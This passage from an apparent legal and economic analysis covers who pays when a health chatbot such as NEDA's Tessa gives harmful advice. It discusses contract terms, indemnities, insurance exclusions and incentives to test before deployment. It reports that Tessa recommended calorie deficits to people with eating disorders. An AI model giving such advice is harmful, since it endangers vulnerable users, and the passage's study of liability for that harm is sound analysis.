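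The act covers tools that materially influence decisions about a person's access to things such as housing, jobs, health care and public benefits. The vendor is usually the "developer", because the term includes anyone who licenses such a tool to others. A company that supplied only a component, such as the underlying model, is not a developer if it did not know someone had built the component into such a tool.

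Suppose a housing charity licenses software to score applicants for its apartments, and the software marks down disabled people. A rejected applicant sues under Colorado's discrimination laws. Section 6-1-1707 of the act requires the court to divide fault between the vendor and the charity. It creates no new joint and several liability, and state law already limits most defendants to paying their own shares of the damages. If the vendor were insolvent, the applicant would probably not recover the vendor's share. The section also adds no new ground for assigning fault to the claimant.

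A vendor is liable only if the charity used the tool in a way that the vendor intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the charity had asked a general office chatbot to rank the applicants, against the vendor's stated purposes, the vendor would owe nothing under this section and the charity would bear the damages alone. This rule is sensible when the vendor is clear about what its tool is for. It would be harder to apply to a case like Tessa's, where the program was for people at risk but Cass ran it on a site that also attracted people who were already ill.

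The act also voids any contract term that makes one party cover liability for the other's discrimination. A vendor could not use its license to pass liability for its biased software on to the housing charity. This rule does not apply if the vendor gave the charity the documentation the act requires and the charity used the tool for a purpose the vendor had not intended. Both parties may still buy insurance.

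None of this would help the NEDA visitor, because the liability section covers only discrimination claims. The act leaves product liability law unchanged. It also excludes chatbots that only give information or recommendations, provided that nobody markets or intends them for the decisions it covers and that their terms of use forbid using them that way. A vendor's duty to tell its customers about material updates within a reasonable time would have mattered most to NEDA, but it has the same limits and only the attorney general can enforce it. The act voids indemnities only for discrimination, so it would not stop a vendor from requiring a Colorado charity to cover the vendor's losses when a chatbot's diet advice puts someone in hospital.

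## Licences, indemnities and insurance

After a court divides damages between the parties, contracts and insurance can change how much each one finally pays. The charity usually has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has one with the developer. Either contract may include an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) or a cap on how much one side can claim from the other. Insurance may then cover some of what remains.

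### What the current terms provide

An integrator that builds on a commercial model normally accepts the developer's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build on its Claude models. OpenAI has a similar services agreement. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the version dated January 1, 2026 repeats the May 2025 wording on excluded damages and reduced services. Limbic's *Terms of Use* (2024) apply further along the chain, to the American patients and clinicians who use its mental health software, which includes a chatbot.

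| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Limbic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No warranty; the customer must warn its users to check facts independently | No warranty that content is accurate; the customer must evaluate it | No warranty; patients agree not to rely on any output |
| Cap on the company's liability | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The customer's payments over the past 12 months | The fees that the person claiming has paid over the past 12 months |
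| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct | Death or injury through Limbic's negligence, and fraud |
| Who covers claims over harmful advice | The customer, if the claim relates to its inputs or to a breach of the usage rules | The customer, if the claim relates to its application or content, or to a breach of the agreement | The clinician accepts "full clinical responsibility" |
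| Changes | New terms can take effect 30 days after posting | Notice of an update is due only if it materially reduces what the service can do | Updates may be automatic |

Both developers promise to defend their customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but not against claims from people made ill by its advice.

OpenAI's rule on updates would not have helped with a change like Tessa's, because it requires notice of reductions and Tessa's upgrade added a feature.

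The developers also restrict health uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any recommendation about diagnosing or treating a condition, including a mental health condition, before it reaches the individual. It exempts general education on nutrition and other wellness topics from this review, but forbids helping to promote eating disorders. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, also forbid promoting disordered eating, and they bar tools that give tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, were stricter and banned any use of the service to provide medical advice.

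A lesson on balanced meals would probably fall within Anthropic's wellness exemption, but recommending a calorie deficit to someone who has just asked about living with an eating disorder looks more like treatment advice. Nobody at NEDA reviewed Tessa's answers before visitors saw them. An integrator that ran such a chatbot on Claude today would risk breaching Anthropic's policy, and could then have to cover Anthropic's losses without any cap.

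Chatbot vendors also limit what they promise. Wysa tells users of one of its apps that it cannot give advice specific to a medical condition. Limbic's patients agree that if they use the software without a clinician, for example while on a waiting list, they are not under the care of Limbic or of the service that offered it. Those patients most need somebody to be responsible, because no professional is reading what the software tells them.

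Some vendors make safety commitments in their terms. Cerina Health's *Organisation Terms and Conditions* (2026), written for British organizations that buy its mental health software, refer to defined safety boundaries, routes for directing users to other help, and a clinical safety case for any component registered as a medical device. A charity can ask to see a safety case and complain if the tool departs from it, but it has nothing to enforce if the vendor offers only a disclaimer.

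The terms may even restrict testing. OpenAI lists "unsolicited safety testing" among the forbidden uses, and Anthropic forbids deliberately bypassing its safeguards without permission. A charity that asks its own chatbot the questions an ordinary visitor would ask is unlikely to breach either rule, but a tester who tries to trick the model might. The integrator should get written permission from the developer before that kind of testing begins.

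### One claim through the chain

In the earlier example, a relapse causes a $1,000,000 loss, with 10% of the fault on the developer, 50% on the integrator and 40% on the charity. If joint and several liability applies and the visitor collects the full amount from the charity, contribution would normally let the charity recover $500,000 from the integrator and $100,000 from the developer.

Suppose the charity paid the integrator $12,000 over the past year, under a license with the same cap as Anthropic's. That cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, so the charity can recover at most $12,000 from the integrator. If the integrator paid the developer $3,000 for the model over the same period, it can recover at most $3,000 from the developer, and only if it has a valid claim. If it does, the charity bears $988,000, the integrator $9,000 and the developer $3,000.

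The charity might not get the $12,000 either. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a breach. An integrator that copied this exclusion could argue that the charity's payment to the visitor is such a loss.

The developer's liability cap doesn't bind the charity, which never agreed to the developer's terms. If the developer is also liable to the visitor, the charity can therefore claim contribution from the developer directly, which in this example would bring in $100,000. But under terms like OpenAI's, the integrator must indemnify the developer for claims related to the integrator's application, including legal fees, and the cap doesn't limit that duty. The developer could then recover the $100,000 from the integrator. If the integrator were insolvent, the developer would bear its own share.

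An indemnity is more dangerous to a charity than a liability cap is. If the integrator's license required the charity to cover every claim related to its website, the charity could have to pay even if the visitor sued only the integrator and won. Many American courts enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence only if the wording makes that coverage clear, and Texas requires the contract to state it specifically. Colorado's new ban on indemnities covers only discrimination.

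### Why the terms do not bind the injured person

The contracts between these organizations cannot take away the visitor's rights, because she never agreed to them. Limbic's liability cap refers to "any end user or third party," but it does not bind a third party who never accepted the terms.

Vendors can try to contract directly with the visitor, as Tessa's terms of service may have done. In the United States, under the Restatement (Third), a seller's disclaimers and limits do not defeat a valid product liability claim for injury caused by a new product. Whether they can defeat a negligence claim varies by state. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital admission form in which patients gave up the right to sue for negligence, partly because a sick person cannot realistically bargain. A visitor seeking help with an eating disorder could make a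 similar argument, though a free chatbot is less of a necessity than hospital care. In England, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

Warnings in the terms may still influence a jury. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, argues in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their lawyer or doctor. That is reasonable to expect of an adult who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a contract, but less so when a charity has recommended the chatbot to people who are ill.

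The visitor can also use the terms as evidence. An integrator that agreed to have a qualified person review health recommendations, and then launched without that review, could hardly call the danger unforeseeable. The same clause helps the developer show that it warned its customer, much as the license in *Sampson* helped HeartWise show which tasks it had left to the clinic.

### When the tool is free

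Cass charged NEDA nothing. If a contract caps liability based on fees, a charity in that position could recover nothing from its vendor, however careless the vendor had been. Anthropic's indemnity for intellectual property claims likewise covers only paid use. The charity also has no payment to withhold or renewal to refuse, the usual ways a small customer puts pressure on a supplier.

A charity that uses a free tool has some bargaining power, because the vendor may want a respected name on its client list or experience with users it could not otherwise reach. The charity is unlikely to get an unlimited indemnity, but it can reasonably ask for notice of changes and copies of test results, which take the vendor little extra work if it already tests the tool. It can also ask for liability to be capped at a fixed sum, such as the limit of the vendor's insurance, because a cap set as a multiple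 of the fees would be zero.

English law generally does not enforce a promise given for nothing unless it is in a deed, a document signed with special formalities. An English charity that receives a free tool should therefore get the vendor's promises in a deed or pay a token fee.

### Clauses that would have settled the Tessa dispute

Cass and NEDA disagreed about matters that a page of contract terms could have decided in advance.

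| Point in dispute | Clause that would have settled it |
|---|---|
| Whether Cass could install the generative feature | The vendor describes in writing any change to the model, its sources or how it composes answers, and waits for the charity's written approval |
| Whether anyone had checked the new version | The vendor supplies a test report for each version, using questions written by the charity's specialists and giving the number of unsafe replies |
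| Whether NEDA reported a generated answer in early 2023 | Whoever learns of a harmful reply sends the other the transcript within two working days, and the vendor replies with the cause and the fix |
| Who wrote the advice about snacks | The vendor keeps a dated record of every scripted reply and its author, which the charity may inspect |

Silence must not count as approval, because the approval clause would then give the charity no protection if nobody read the vendor's notice. The vendor needs an exception for urgent security repairs, which it must report afterwards. The charity also needs the right to switch the tool off immediately without penalty.

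If NEDA had approved the generative feature, it could not have told a court that it knew nothing about it. A small charity may also approve a change without understanding it, so the approval clause is useful to a charity only if it comes with the test report. A clinical director would learn very little from "We are improving the question-and-answer feature", but she would know what to do with a report that the new version suggested a calorie target in 12 of 200 conversations.

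An integrator cannot promise notice of model changes if the developer may make them without telling it. Under such a licence, the integrator should use a fixed version of the model if the developer offers one, and otherwise repeat the tests on a schedule.

The incident clause might have made the biggest difference. After Ostroff's complaint, its duty to explain the cause would have required somebody to find out who had added the advice about snacks.

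### Legal limits on terms between organizations

In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, an exclusion in a business's standard terms must be reasonable.

The ban on excluding liability for injury protects the victim, not the charity. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with its driver, whose negligence killed a man. His widow recovered damages from the company, which then relied on a contract term requiring its customer to cover the loss. The Court of Appeal upheld the term because the widow had been paid and the Act did not govern how the two businesses shared the cost. An integrator could use the same reasoning to defend an indemnity from a charity.

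The charity has a better chance of challenging the cap as unreasonable. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population, so the council set its local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The supplier's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000. The courts held that limit unreasonable, partly because the supplier had the stronger bargaining position and £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), two experienced companies had negotiated the contract, and the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the price paid. A charity that accepted a vendor's standard terms is closer to the council's position. If the tool was free, a judge might think it fair for its supplier to accept little risk. But under the Act, judges must also consider whether the party relying on a fixed cap could have insured against the loss.

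The Act may not apply to the contract with the model's developer. Under Anthropic's terms for British customers, Irish law governs the contract and disputes go to arbitration in Dublin. An English integrator could invoke the Act only by showing that the choice of law was mainly a way to evade it, which would be hard because its contract is with an Irish company.

The EU directive bars companies from limiting an injured person's claim, but mostly leaves them free to divide the cost among themselves. A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product can normally seek reimbursement from that company if the software was defective. It loses that right if it agreed to waive it and the software maker was a small enterprise when it supplied the software. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million, so the largest model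 developers don't qualify.

The rule could affect a charity that builds a small vendor's chatbot into its own health app. The charity might count as the app's manufacturer and be strictly liable to a visitor for a defect in the chatbot, but be unable to recover anything from the vendor because of a waiver in the licence. The waiver would not stop the visitor from suing the vendor. Before signing such a waiver, the charity should check whether its own insurance covers the app.

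American law gives charities less help. Courts usually enforce liability caps between organizations, though many make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a contract cannot protect a party from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, so section 1668 limits Anthropic's cap, but it would not apply to ordinary carelessness about diet advice.

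### Which insurance policy responds

Most charities have general liability insurance, which pays when someone is hurt by accident, such as in a fall on the stairs. The standard American form covers "bodily injury," including sickness and disease. A relapse that puts someone in hospital fits that definition better than distress without physical symptoms. But insurers often exclude professional services, and could argue that guidance on eating disorders is a professional service.

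Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in giving advice or treatment. Coverage usually depends on how the charity described its services when it applied, so a policy for helpline counselors may not extend to a chatbot that replaces them. A vendor like Cass would more likely carry technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers software failures. Insurers designed it mainly for customers' financial losses, and many policies exclude bodily injury. A relapse caused by a chatbot's advice can therefore fall outside every policy the charity and its vendor hold.

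Professional and technology insurance policies often exclude liability that the policyholder has only because it signed a contract. A charity that agreed to indemnify its vendor might have to cover the vendor's losses without its insurer's help.

### Exclusions for generative AI

In January 2026 the gap widened. Verisk, whose ISO forms are the basis of most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI:

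- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. That describes the upgraded Tessa but probably not the scripted version. The words "arising out of" matter as much as the definition, because American courts tend to read them broadly. If a visitor sued NEDA over its staff's failure to act on complaints, an insurer could still argue that her injury arose out of generative AI.

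Other insurers have gone further. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for its directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. The exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, expressly including promises made by a chatbot, so it would exclude a case like *Moffatt*. Each insurer decides whether to attach such exclusions, and a charity may discover one only by reading the endorsements at renewal. The safest course is to ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers an injury caused by the chatbot's advice, and to keep the answer.

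### Dedicated AI cover and testing

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures, and they assess the tool's performance before setting a price. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered performance guarantees since 2018 for AI models that its own experts have assessed. AIUC, an American start-up, ties insurance to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes independent tests for harmful and invented output.

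Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first assesses how well a model performs, and the policy can pay if the model later does worse. The company's example was a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. This trigger suits a customer service tool, where losses grow with the number of errors, but it would suit NEDA's chatbot Tessa badly. NEDA estimated that only 0.1% of Tessa's messages were off-message, so its accuracy would barely have fallen even though a few visitors received dangerous advice. A charity should look for a policy that responds to a single harmful answer, and for tests that count dangerous answers separately from merely wrong ones.

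Ordinary insurers seldom test anything themselves and rely on what the applicant tells them. In England, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to present its risks fairly, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the applicant deliberately or recklessly left something out. In most American states, an insurer can cancel a policy from the start over a material misstatement. A charity that tells its insurer it reviews its chatbot's output, but does not, could therefore lose its cover.

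Professional policies usually cover claims made during the policy year and exclude problems that the policyholder already knew about. If NEDA had renewed such a policy between the October 2022 complaint and Maxwell's conversation without mentioning the complaint, its insurer could have cited the omission as a reason not to pay. Many policies let a charity report a troubling incident before anyone sues, so that the current year's policy covers any claim that follows from it. The transcripts and explanations required by an incident clause would provide most of the information needed for that report.

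The charity can also ask to become an additional insured on the vendor's policy. It could then claim on that policy directly, regardless of the liability cap in the licence, if the policy covers bodily injury and has no AI exclusion. A certificate showing that the vendor has insurance does not give the charity this right.

Insurance also protects the injured person if the vendor becomes insolvent. The vendor's insurer generally must still pay covered claims after a bankruptcy, and in England the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets the visitor sue an insolvent company's insurer directly. In the example, if a $500,000 policy covered the integrator's share, the charity would owe only its own $400,000.

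## How each allocation changes the incentive to test

Once someone is hurt, damages, contracts and insurance can only shift the loss from one party to another. But they also affect how much each organization expects to pay for harm, and so whether it gains by finding dangerous answers before anyone is hurt. The main precaution is pre-deployment testing, which checks a tool for dangerous output before the public can use it.

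Under Learned Hand's formula, which courts also use for design defects, a party should take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents (B < P × L). Hand set this out in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody on board. According to Harvard's *Law and Economics*, he weighed the probability of the barge breaking away and the likely damage against the burden of preventing it. He held the barge's owner liable because the winds were strong, the harbor was busy and the cargo was valuable.

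The formula shows whether a precaution is worthwhile, but not which of several parties should bear the loss if nobody takes it. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That works well when only one party has a sensible precaution available. But a vendor and a charity can each test a chatbot, and each can catch faults the other misses.

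### What testing costs and what it saves

Suppose fifty charities license the same chatbot, and each has 10,000 conversations with visitors a year. One conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, and one in 100 of those leads to a loss of $200,000. That makes 500 dangerous conversations and five losses, so the expected harm is $1,000,000 a year, or $20,000 per charity.

The vendor can run a central test that costs $300,000 a year and removes 80% of the harm. Each charity can also have its own specialists question the chatbot and report bad answers. This local check costs $1,500 a year and halves whatever harm remains.

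| Who tests | Cost of testing | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Charities only | $75,000 | $500,000 | $575,000 |
| Vendor only | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Both | $375,000 | $100,000 | $475,000 |

The total cost of testing and expected harm is lowest when both the vendor and the charities test. After the vendor's test, each charity can still spend $1,500 to cut its visitors' expected harm from $4,000 to $2,000. After the charities' local checks, the vendor can still spend $300,000 to prevent $400,000 of expected harm. Each precaution therefore passes the Hand formula even when the other party has already acted.

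Calabresi's approach is hard to apply here. The charities look like the cheapest cost avoider because they spend 15 cents for each dollar of harm they prevent, while the vendor spends 37.5 cents. But if only one side tests, it should be the vendor, because its test prevents much more harm.

### Who tests under each rule

Assume for now that the vendor and the charities do not negotiate, that everyone can pay the damages they owe, and that injured visitors always recover what the law allows them.

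If only the charities are liable, each expects to pay $20,000 a year in damages. Checking the tool costs a charity $1,500 and cuts that to $10,000, so all fifty charities check it. The vendor pays no damages whether or not it tests, so it doesn't test. The total cost is $575,000.

If only the vendor is liable, it tests, because a $300,000 test saves it $800,000 in damages. The charities gain nothing by checking, and the total cost is $500,000. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that when two sides can each reduce a risk, holding one of them strictly liable leaves the other with no reason to take care.

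Under a fixed 50/50 split, in which the vendor and the charity each pay half of every loss, one side tests and the other does not. Each pays the whole cost of its own test but receives only half of the saving. If the vendor has tested, a check costs a charity $1,500 but saves it $1,000, and if the charities have checked, the vendor's test costs $300,000 but saves it $200,000. If the other side has done nothing, a charity's check saves it $5,000 and the vendor's test saves it $400,000, so either is worth doing.

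The vendor can often choose which side that is, because it releases the tool before the charities use it. If the charities know that the tool is untested, they will check it, and the vendor will pay half of the remaining harm, or $250,000. If the vendor tests, the charities will not check, and the vendor will pay $300,000 for the test plus $100,000 in damages. A vendor that thinks ahead will therefore leave the testing to its customers, which raises the total cost from $500,000 to $575,000. (Juries that divide fault by percentage do not apply a fixed split, since they can assign a smaller share to a party that tested properly.)

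Under a negligence rule that requires each party to do its own test, a party that tests owes nothing. A charity that skips its check is liable for at least the $2,000 of harm the check would have prevented, which is more than the $1,500 it saved. A vendor that skips its test is liable for at least $400,000, which is more than the $300,000 it saved. Both parties therefore test, and the total cost falls to $475,000.

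One drawback of negligence, however, is that if everyone has been careful, the injured visitors bear the remaining $100,000 a year. On average, one person every two years would lose $200,000 and recover nothing. Courts must also know which tests to require. If the vendor's test removed 90% of the harm instead of 80%, a local check would save only $1,000 per charity, and requiring it would waste money.

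A combined rule would compensate the visitors and preserve the incentive to test for both the vendor and the charities. The vendor would be strictly liable, but a charity that had skipped its check would pay for the extra harm. Each charity would then spend $1,500 to avoid paying $2,000, and the vendor would spend $300,000 to avoid paying $400,000. European law could come close to this by combining strict liability for the vendor with national negligence law for the charity, if the vendor can recover the charity's share.

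| Rule | Does the vendor test? | Do the charities check? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the charities are liable | No | Yes | $575,000 |
| Only the vendor is liable | Yes | No | $500,000 |
| Fixed 50/50 split | Only if the charities don't | Only if the vendor doesn't | $500,000 or $575,000 |
| Negligence, with a test required of each | Yes | Yes | $475,000, of which visitors bear $100,000 |
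| Strict liability for the vendor, unless the charity skipped its check | Yes | Yes | $475,000 |

These results depend on injured people suing and winning. Suppose they recover only a third of their losses, because some never connect their illness with the chatbot and others cannot prove the link. If only the vendor is liable, its test saves it about $267,000, less than the test costs, so it stops testing. Testing is worthwhile for the vendor only if it expects to pay more than 37.5% of the harm. For a charity that is solely liable, the threshold is only 15%, because its check is so cheap.

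### A vendor with little to lose

Suppose that only the vendor is liable and that it is worth $250,000. That is the most it can lose, and the test costs more, so it does not test. The charities are not liable, so they do not check either. The total cost is $1,000,000, the same as with no liability. In an average year, five injured visitors with $1,000,000 in losses would have to share $250,000.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) sets out the general theory. A party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000, because it cannot pay more. Under strict liability, a party with very few assets takes no care, and care increases with assets. Parties that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause also take up dangerous activities too readily, since other people bear part of the cost. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear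 plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The problem is less severe under negligence, because a party that takes proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability it still pays for the accidents that care does not prevent. Suppose that the vendor is worth $400,000 and that losses arrive at their average rate. Under strict liability, it would be ruined even if it tested, because it would pay $300,000 for testing and $200,000 in remaining damages. A vendor therefore has a clear reason to test only if it is worth more than $500,000. Under negligence, the vendor would have $100,000 left after testing, so any vendor worth more than $300,000 has a reason to test, but the vendor worth $250,000 still does not.

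This is a good argument for keeping the charities liable too. If they are liable for skipping their own checks, they will check even when the vendor has no reason to test, and the total cost will be $575,000 instead of $1,000,000. Joint and several liability also gives a charity a reason to ask about the vendor's finances before signing, because the charity may have to pay the vendor's share.

Limits on a charity's liability weaken this backstop. In Massachusetts, the usual cap is $20,000. For a charity that expects one serious injury every ten years, the cap reduces expected liability from $20,000 a year to $2,000. A local check would then save it only $1,000, which is less than the check costs. If all fifty charities had such a cap and only they were liable, nobody would have a financial reason to test, though many charities would check anyway because they care about their visitors.

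Insurance can help, but the vendors who most need it, those with the fewest assets, have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's party with $30,000 insured itself for $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses it would never have borne. Shavell (2005) examined two remedies, minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance. If the law required the chatbot's vendor to insure against all of the harm, a fair premium would be $1,000,000 a year for an untested tool and $200,000 for a tested one, so the vendor would test. This works only if the insurer can verify the test. Otherwise, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the insured vendor has even less reason to be careful.

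Compulsory insurance would also put some vendors out of business. The test and the premium would cost $500,000 a year, so the vendor would have to charge each charity $10,000. If the chatbot is worth less than that in total, the public is better off without it. But much of the benefit goes to visitors, whom the vendor cannot charge. Herbosch considers this gap between who benefits and who pays one of the few ways AI differs from ordinary products. A vendor that pays for all the harm and receives little of the benefit may withdraw a tool that does more good than harm.

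### Why bargaining may not repair a bad rule

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain easily, they will reach the efficient arrangement no matter whom the law makes liable. In the chatbot example, suppose only the charities are liable and all of them check. The vendor's test would reduce each charity's remaining liability from $10,000 to $2,000, so each would pay up to $8,000 for it. Together they would pay up to $400,000 for a test that costs $300,000. If the vendor raised its price by $7,000 per charity and ran the test, it would gain $50,000 and each charity would gain $1,000.

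Similarly, if only the vendor is liable, it could offer a $1,750 discount to each charity that checks. The check costs the charity $1,500 and saves the vendor $2,000, so both gain. Under either rule, bargaining would lead to both tests and a total cost of $475,000.

But the vendor might take the extra $7,000 and not test, and a charity would have great difficulty finding this out from experience. A charity that does its own checks can expect a serious injury about once in 20 years with an untested tool and once in 100 years with a tested one. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will not pay more for the tested one, so the vendor has no commercial reason to test. A report from an independent auditor would help if the charities trusted the auditor.

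A free license removes the price that the bargain depends on. Cass charged NEDA nothing, so NEDA had no payment to increase in return for a test. A charity in that position could offer to start paying, but many accept a free tool because they have no budget for one.

The number of buyers is also a problem. No single charity would spend $300,000 to save $8,000. At least 38 of the 50 would have to contribute $8,000 each, and a charity that refused would still benefit, because the vendor's repairs reach everyone who uses the tool. Even if all 50 paid $6,000, each would gain only $2,000, which legal fees could easily use up. A national association or public health service that bought the tool for all 50 could avoid most of those fees.

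Contracts can also undermine a good rule. If the law makes only the vendor liable but the license requires each charity to cover the vendor's losses, the charities bear the whole loss again. A well-informed charity would demand a tested tool or a lower price in return, but one that accepts the standard terms without reading them would get neither, and the total cost would rise from $500,000 to $575,000.

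The visitors are not party to any of these bargains. Their exclusion matters most when the vendor cannot pay and the charity is immune, because the visitors then bear the loss and neither organization has a financial reason to test.

### How many clean conversations are enough

It takes a surprisingly large test to show that a rare failure is absent. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. The chance that a single random conversation is clean is 0.999, and the chance that *n* independent conversations are all clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

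0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Dividing three by the failure rate is a quick way to get the figure of about 3,000 conversations. Stopping after 500 conversations without a failure would give the tester little assurance, because a chatbot with this fault would pass that test about 61% of the time. If one conversation in the sample fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total to support the same conclusion.

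In the worked example, the vendor's test reduces the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Confirming that the rate is no higher than 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 conversations without a failure. The vendor would have to repeat this check after any update that might change the answers.

Random testing on this scale should happen centrally. If fifty charities each ran 3,000 conversations, they would run 150,000 in total to learn what the vendor could learn from 3,000. Software can produce and screen many of the conversations, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide what counts as dangerous.

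Local checks can cost much less than random testing because specialists can target risky questions. A charity that asks twenty ordinary questions a month has about a 21% chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 fault in a year. If its specialists know which questions are risky, and those questions produce a bad answer one time in 50, asking about 150 of them gives it a 95% chance of finding the fault. Sharon Maxwell found harmful advice from Tessa in one conversation. Targeted questions find only the dangers that somebody has thought of, so they cannot replace the vendor's random sample.

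### Why a vendor might prefer not to know

A company may be better off not knowing what testing would reveal. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) finds that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to find out how dangerous their activities are. Under negligence, whether the incentive is right depends on what the court examines.

Suppose a vendor is about to add a generative feature to its chatbot. There is a 10% chance that the feature has a hidden fault that would cause $1,000,000 of harm. Leaving the feature out would cost the vendor $150,000 in lost business, and a test that always finds the fault costs $20,000.

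If the vendor releases the feature untested, the expected harm is $100,000. If it tests first, it spends $20,000 and has a 10% chance of having to give up the feature, for a total expected cost of $35,000. Under strict liability, the vendor pays for the harm, so it tests because that costs less.

Suppose the court applies negligence and asks only whether the vendor acted reasonably on what it knew. Releasing the feature untested looks reasonable, because the expected harm of $100,000 is less than the $150,000 cost of leaving the feature out. The vendor then has no incentive to test, because testing has an expected cost of $35,000 and not testing leaves it owing nothing. The incentive returns if the court also asks whether the vendor should have tested. Skipping the test is then negligent, because for $20,000 it would have lowered the expected cost from $100,000 to $35,000. In a case like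 Tessa's, the visitor's lawyer should therefore focus more on what Cass did to check the upgrade than on what it knew.

Reed and colleagues argue that putting the full regulatory burden on one party makes it responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. This objection is fair when the party could not have found out about the problem. But a vendor's knowledge depends partly on how much it tests, so a rule that excuses vendors for what they don't know gives them a reason not to test.

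A duty to disclose test results can also discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they cannot tell whether the firm is hiding something or never tested, so the firm loses only some of its sales. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm has to publish bad results too, which makes testing less attractive.

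Suppose a test costs $30,000 and is equally likely to produce good or bad results. Publishing good results would increase the vendor's profit by $100,000, and publishing bad results would reduce it by $60,000. If disclosure is voluntary, silence reduces profit by $10,000, because customers suspect bad results. A vendor that tests can withhold bad results, so it gains $45,000 on average before paying for the test, while one that does not test loses $10,000. The test is therefore worth $55,000, so the vendor tests. If disclosure is mandatory, silence does not reduce profit, because customers know that a silent vendor has not tested. A vendor that tests must publish bad results too, so the test is worth only $20,000 and the vendor does not test.

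Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of the information that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more of it. This also holds under negligence, because firms that take proper care owe nothing and customers still bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers know they will be compensated for any harm and so bad test results do not put them off buying.

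That last finding assumes that customers cannot reduce the risk themselves. A charity that knew its chatbot handled diet questions badly could block them or send those visitors to a person, so disclosure would still be valuable under strict liability. The finding about mandatory disclosure also applies only when testing is optional. Polinsky and Shavell accept that requiring disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms test. A license clause that requires a test report for every new version mandates both testing and disclosure on a small scale. The vendor cannot avoid the duty by not testing, because failing to supply a report is a breach. A clause that only requires the vendor to hand over "any test results it holds" gives it a reason not to test.

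### When a professional can check the advice

A doctor or lawyer can also check an individual answer before acting on it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, compares the effects of holding the professional liable and holding the AI company liable. In its model, the AI company is both the developer and the vendor.

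A professional in the model must decide whether to do something risky, such as give a treatment, which will harm a third party if conditions are bad. The tool advises whether conditions are good. With probability *p*, the tool relies on sound information and its advice is correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating and its advice is correct half the time, so its overall chance of being correct is (1 + *p*) ÷ 2. The professional can spend resources to check the advice, which exposes some but not all hallucinations. The vendor can spend resources to raise *p* above a publicly known baseline, but nobody else can see whether it has done so.

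If the professional is liable, they check the advice exactly when checking is worthwhile, because they bear all the consequences. The vendor, however, invests nothing in accuracy, because it does not pay for the harm and cannot charge more for an improvement its customer cannot see. If customers could see accuracy, the vendor could charge more for it, and holding the professional liable would produce the best possible outcome. The same inability to see accuracy prevents the fifty charities from paying their vendor to test.

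If the vendor is liable, it invests in accuracy, although less than would be ideal. The professional then usually checks too little and takes too many risks, because the vendor will pay for any harm. But a professional who expects not to check the tool's output, and fears that a mistake would hurt their reputation, may refuse to use a tool that would have helped.

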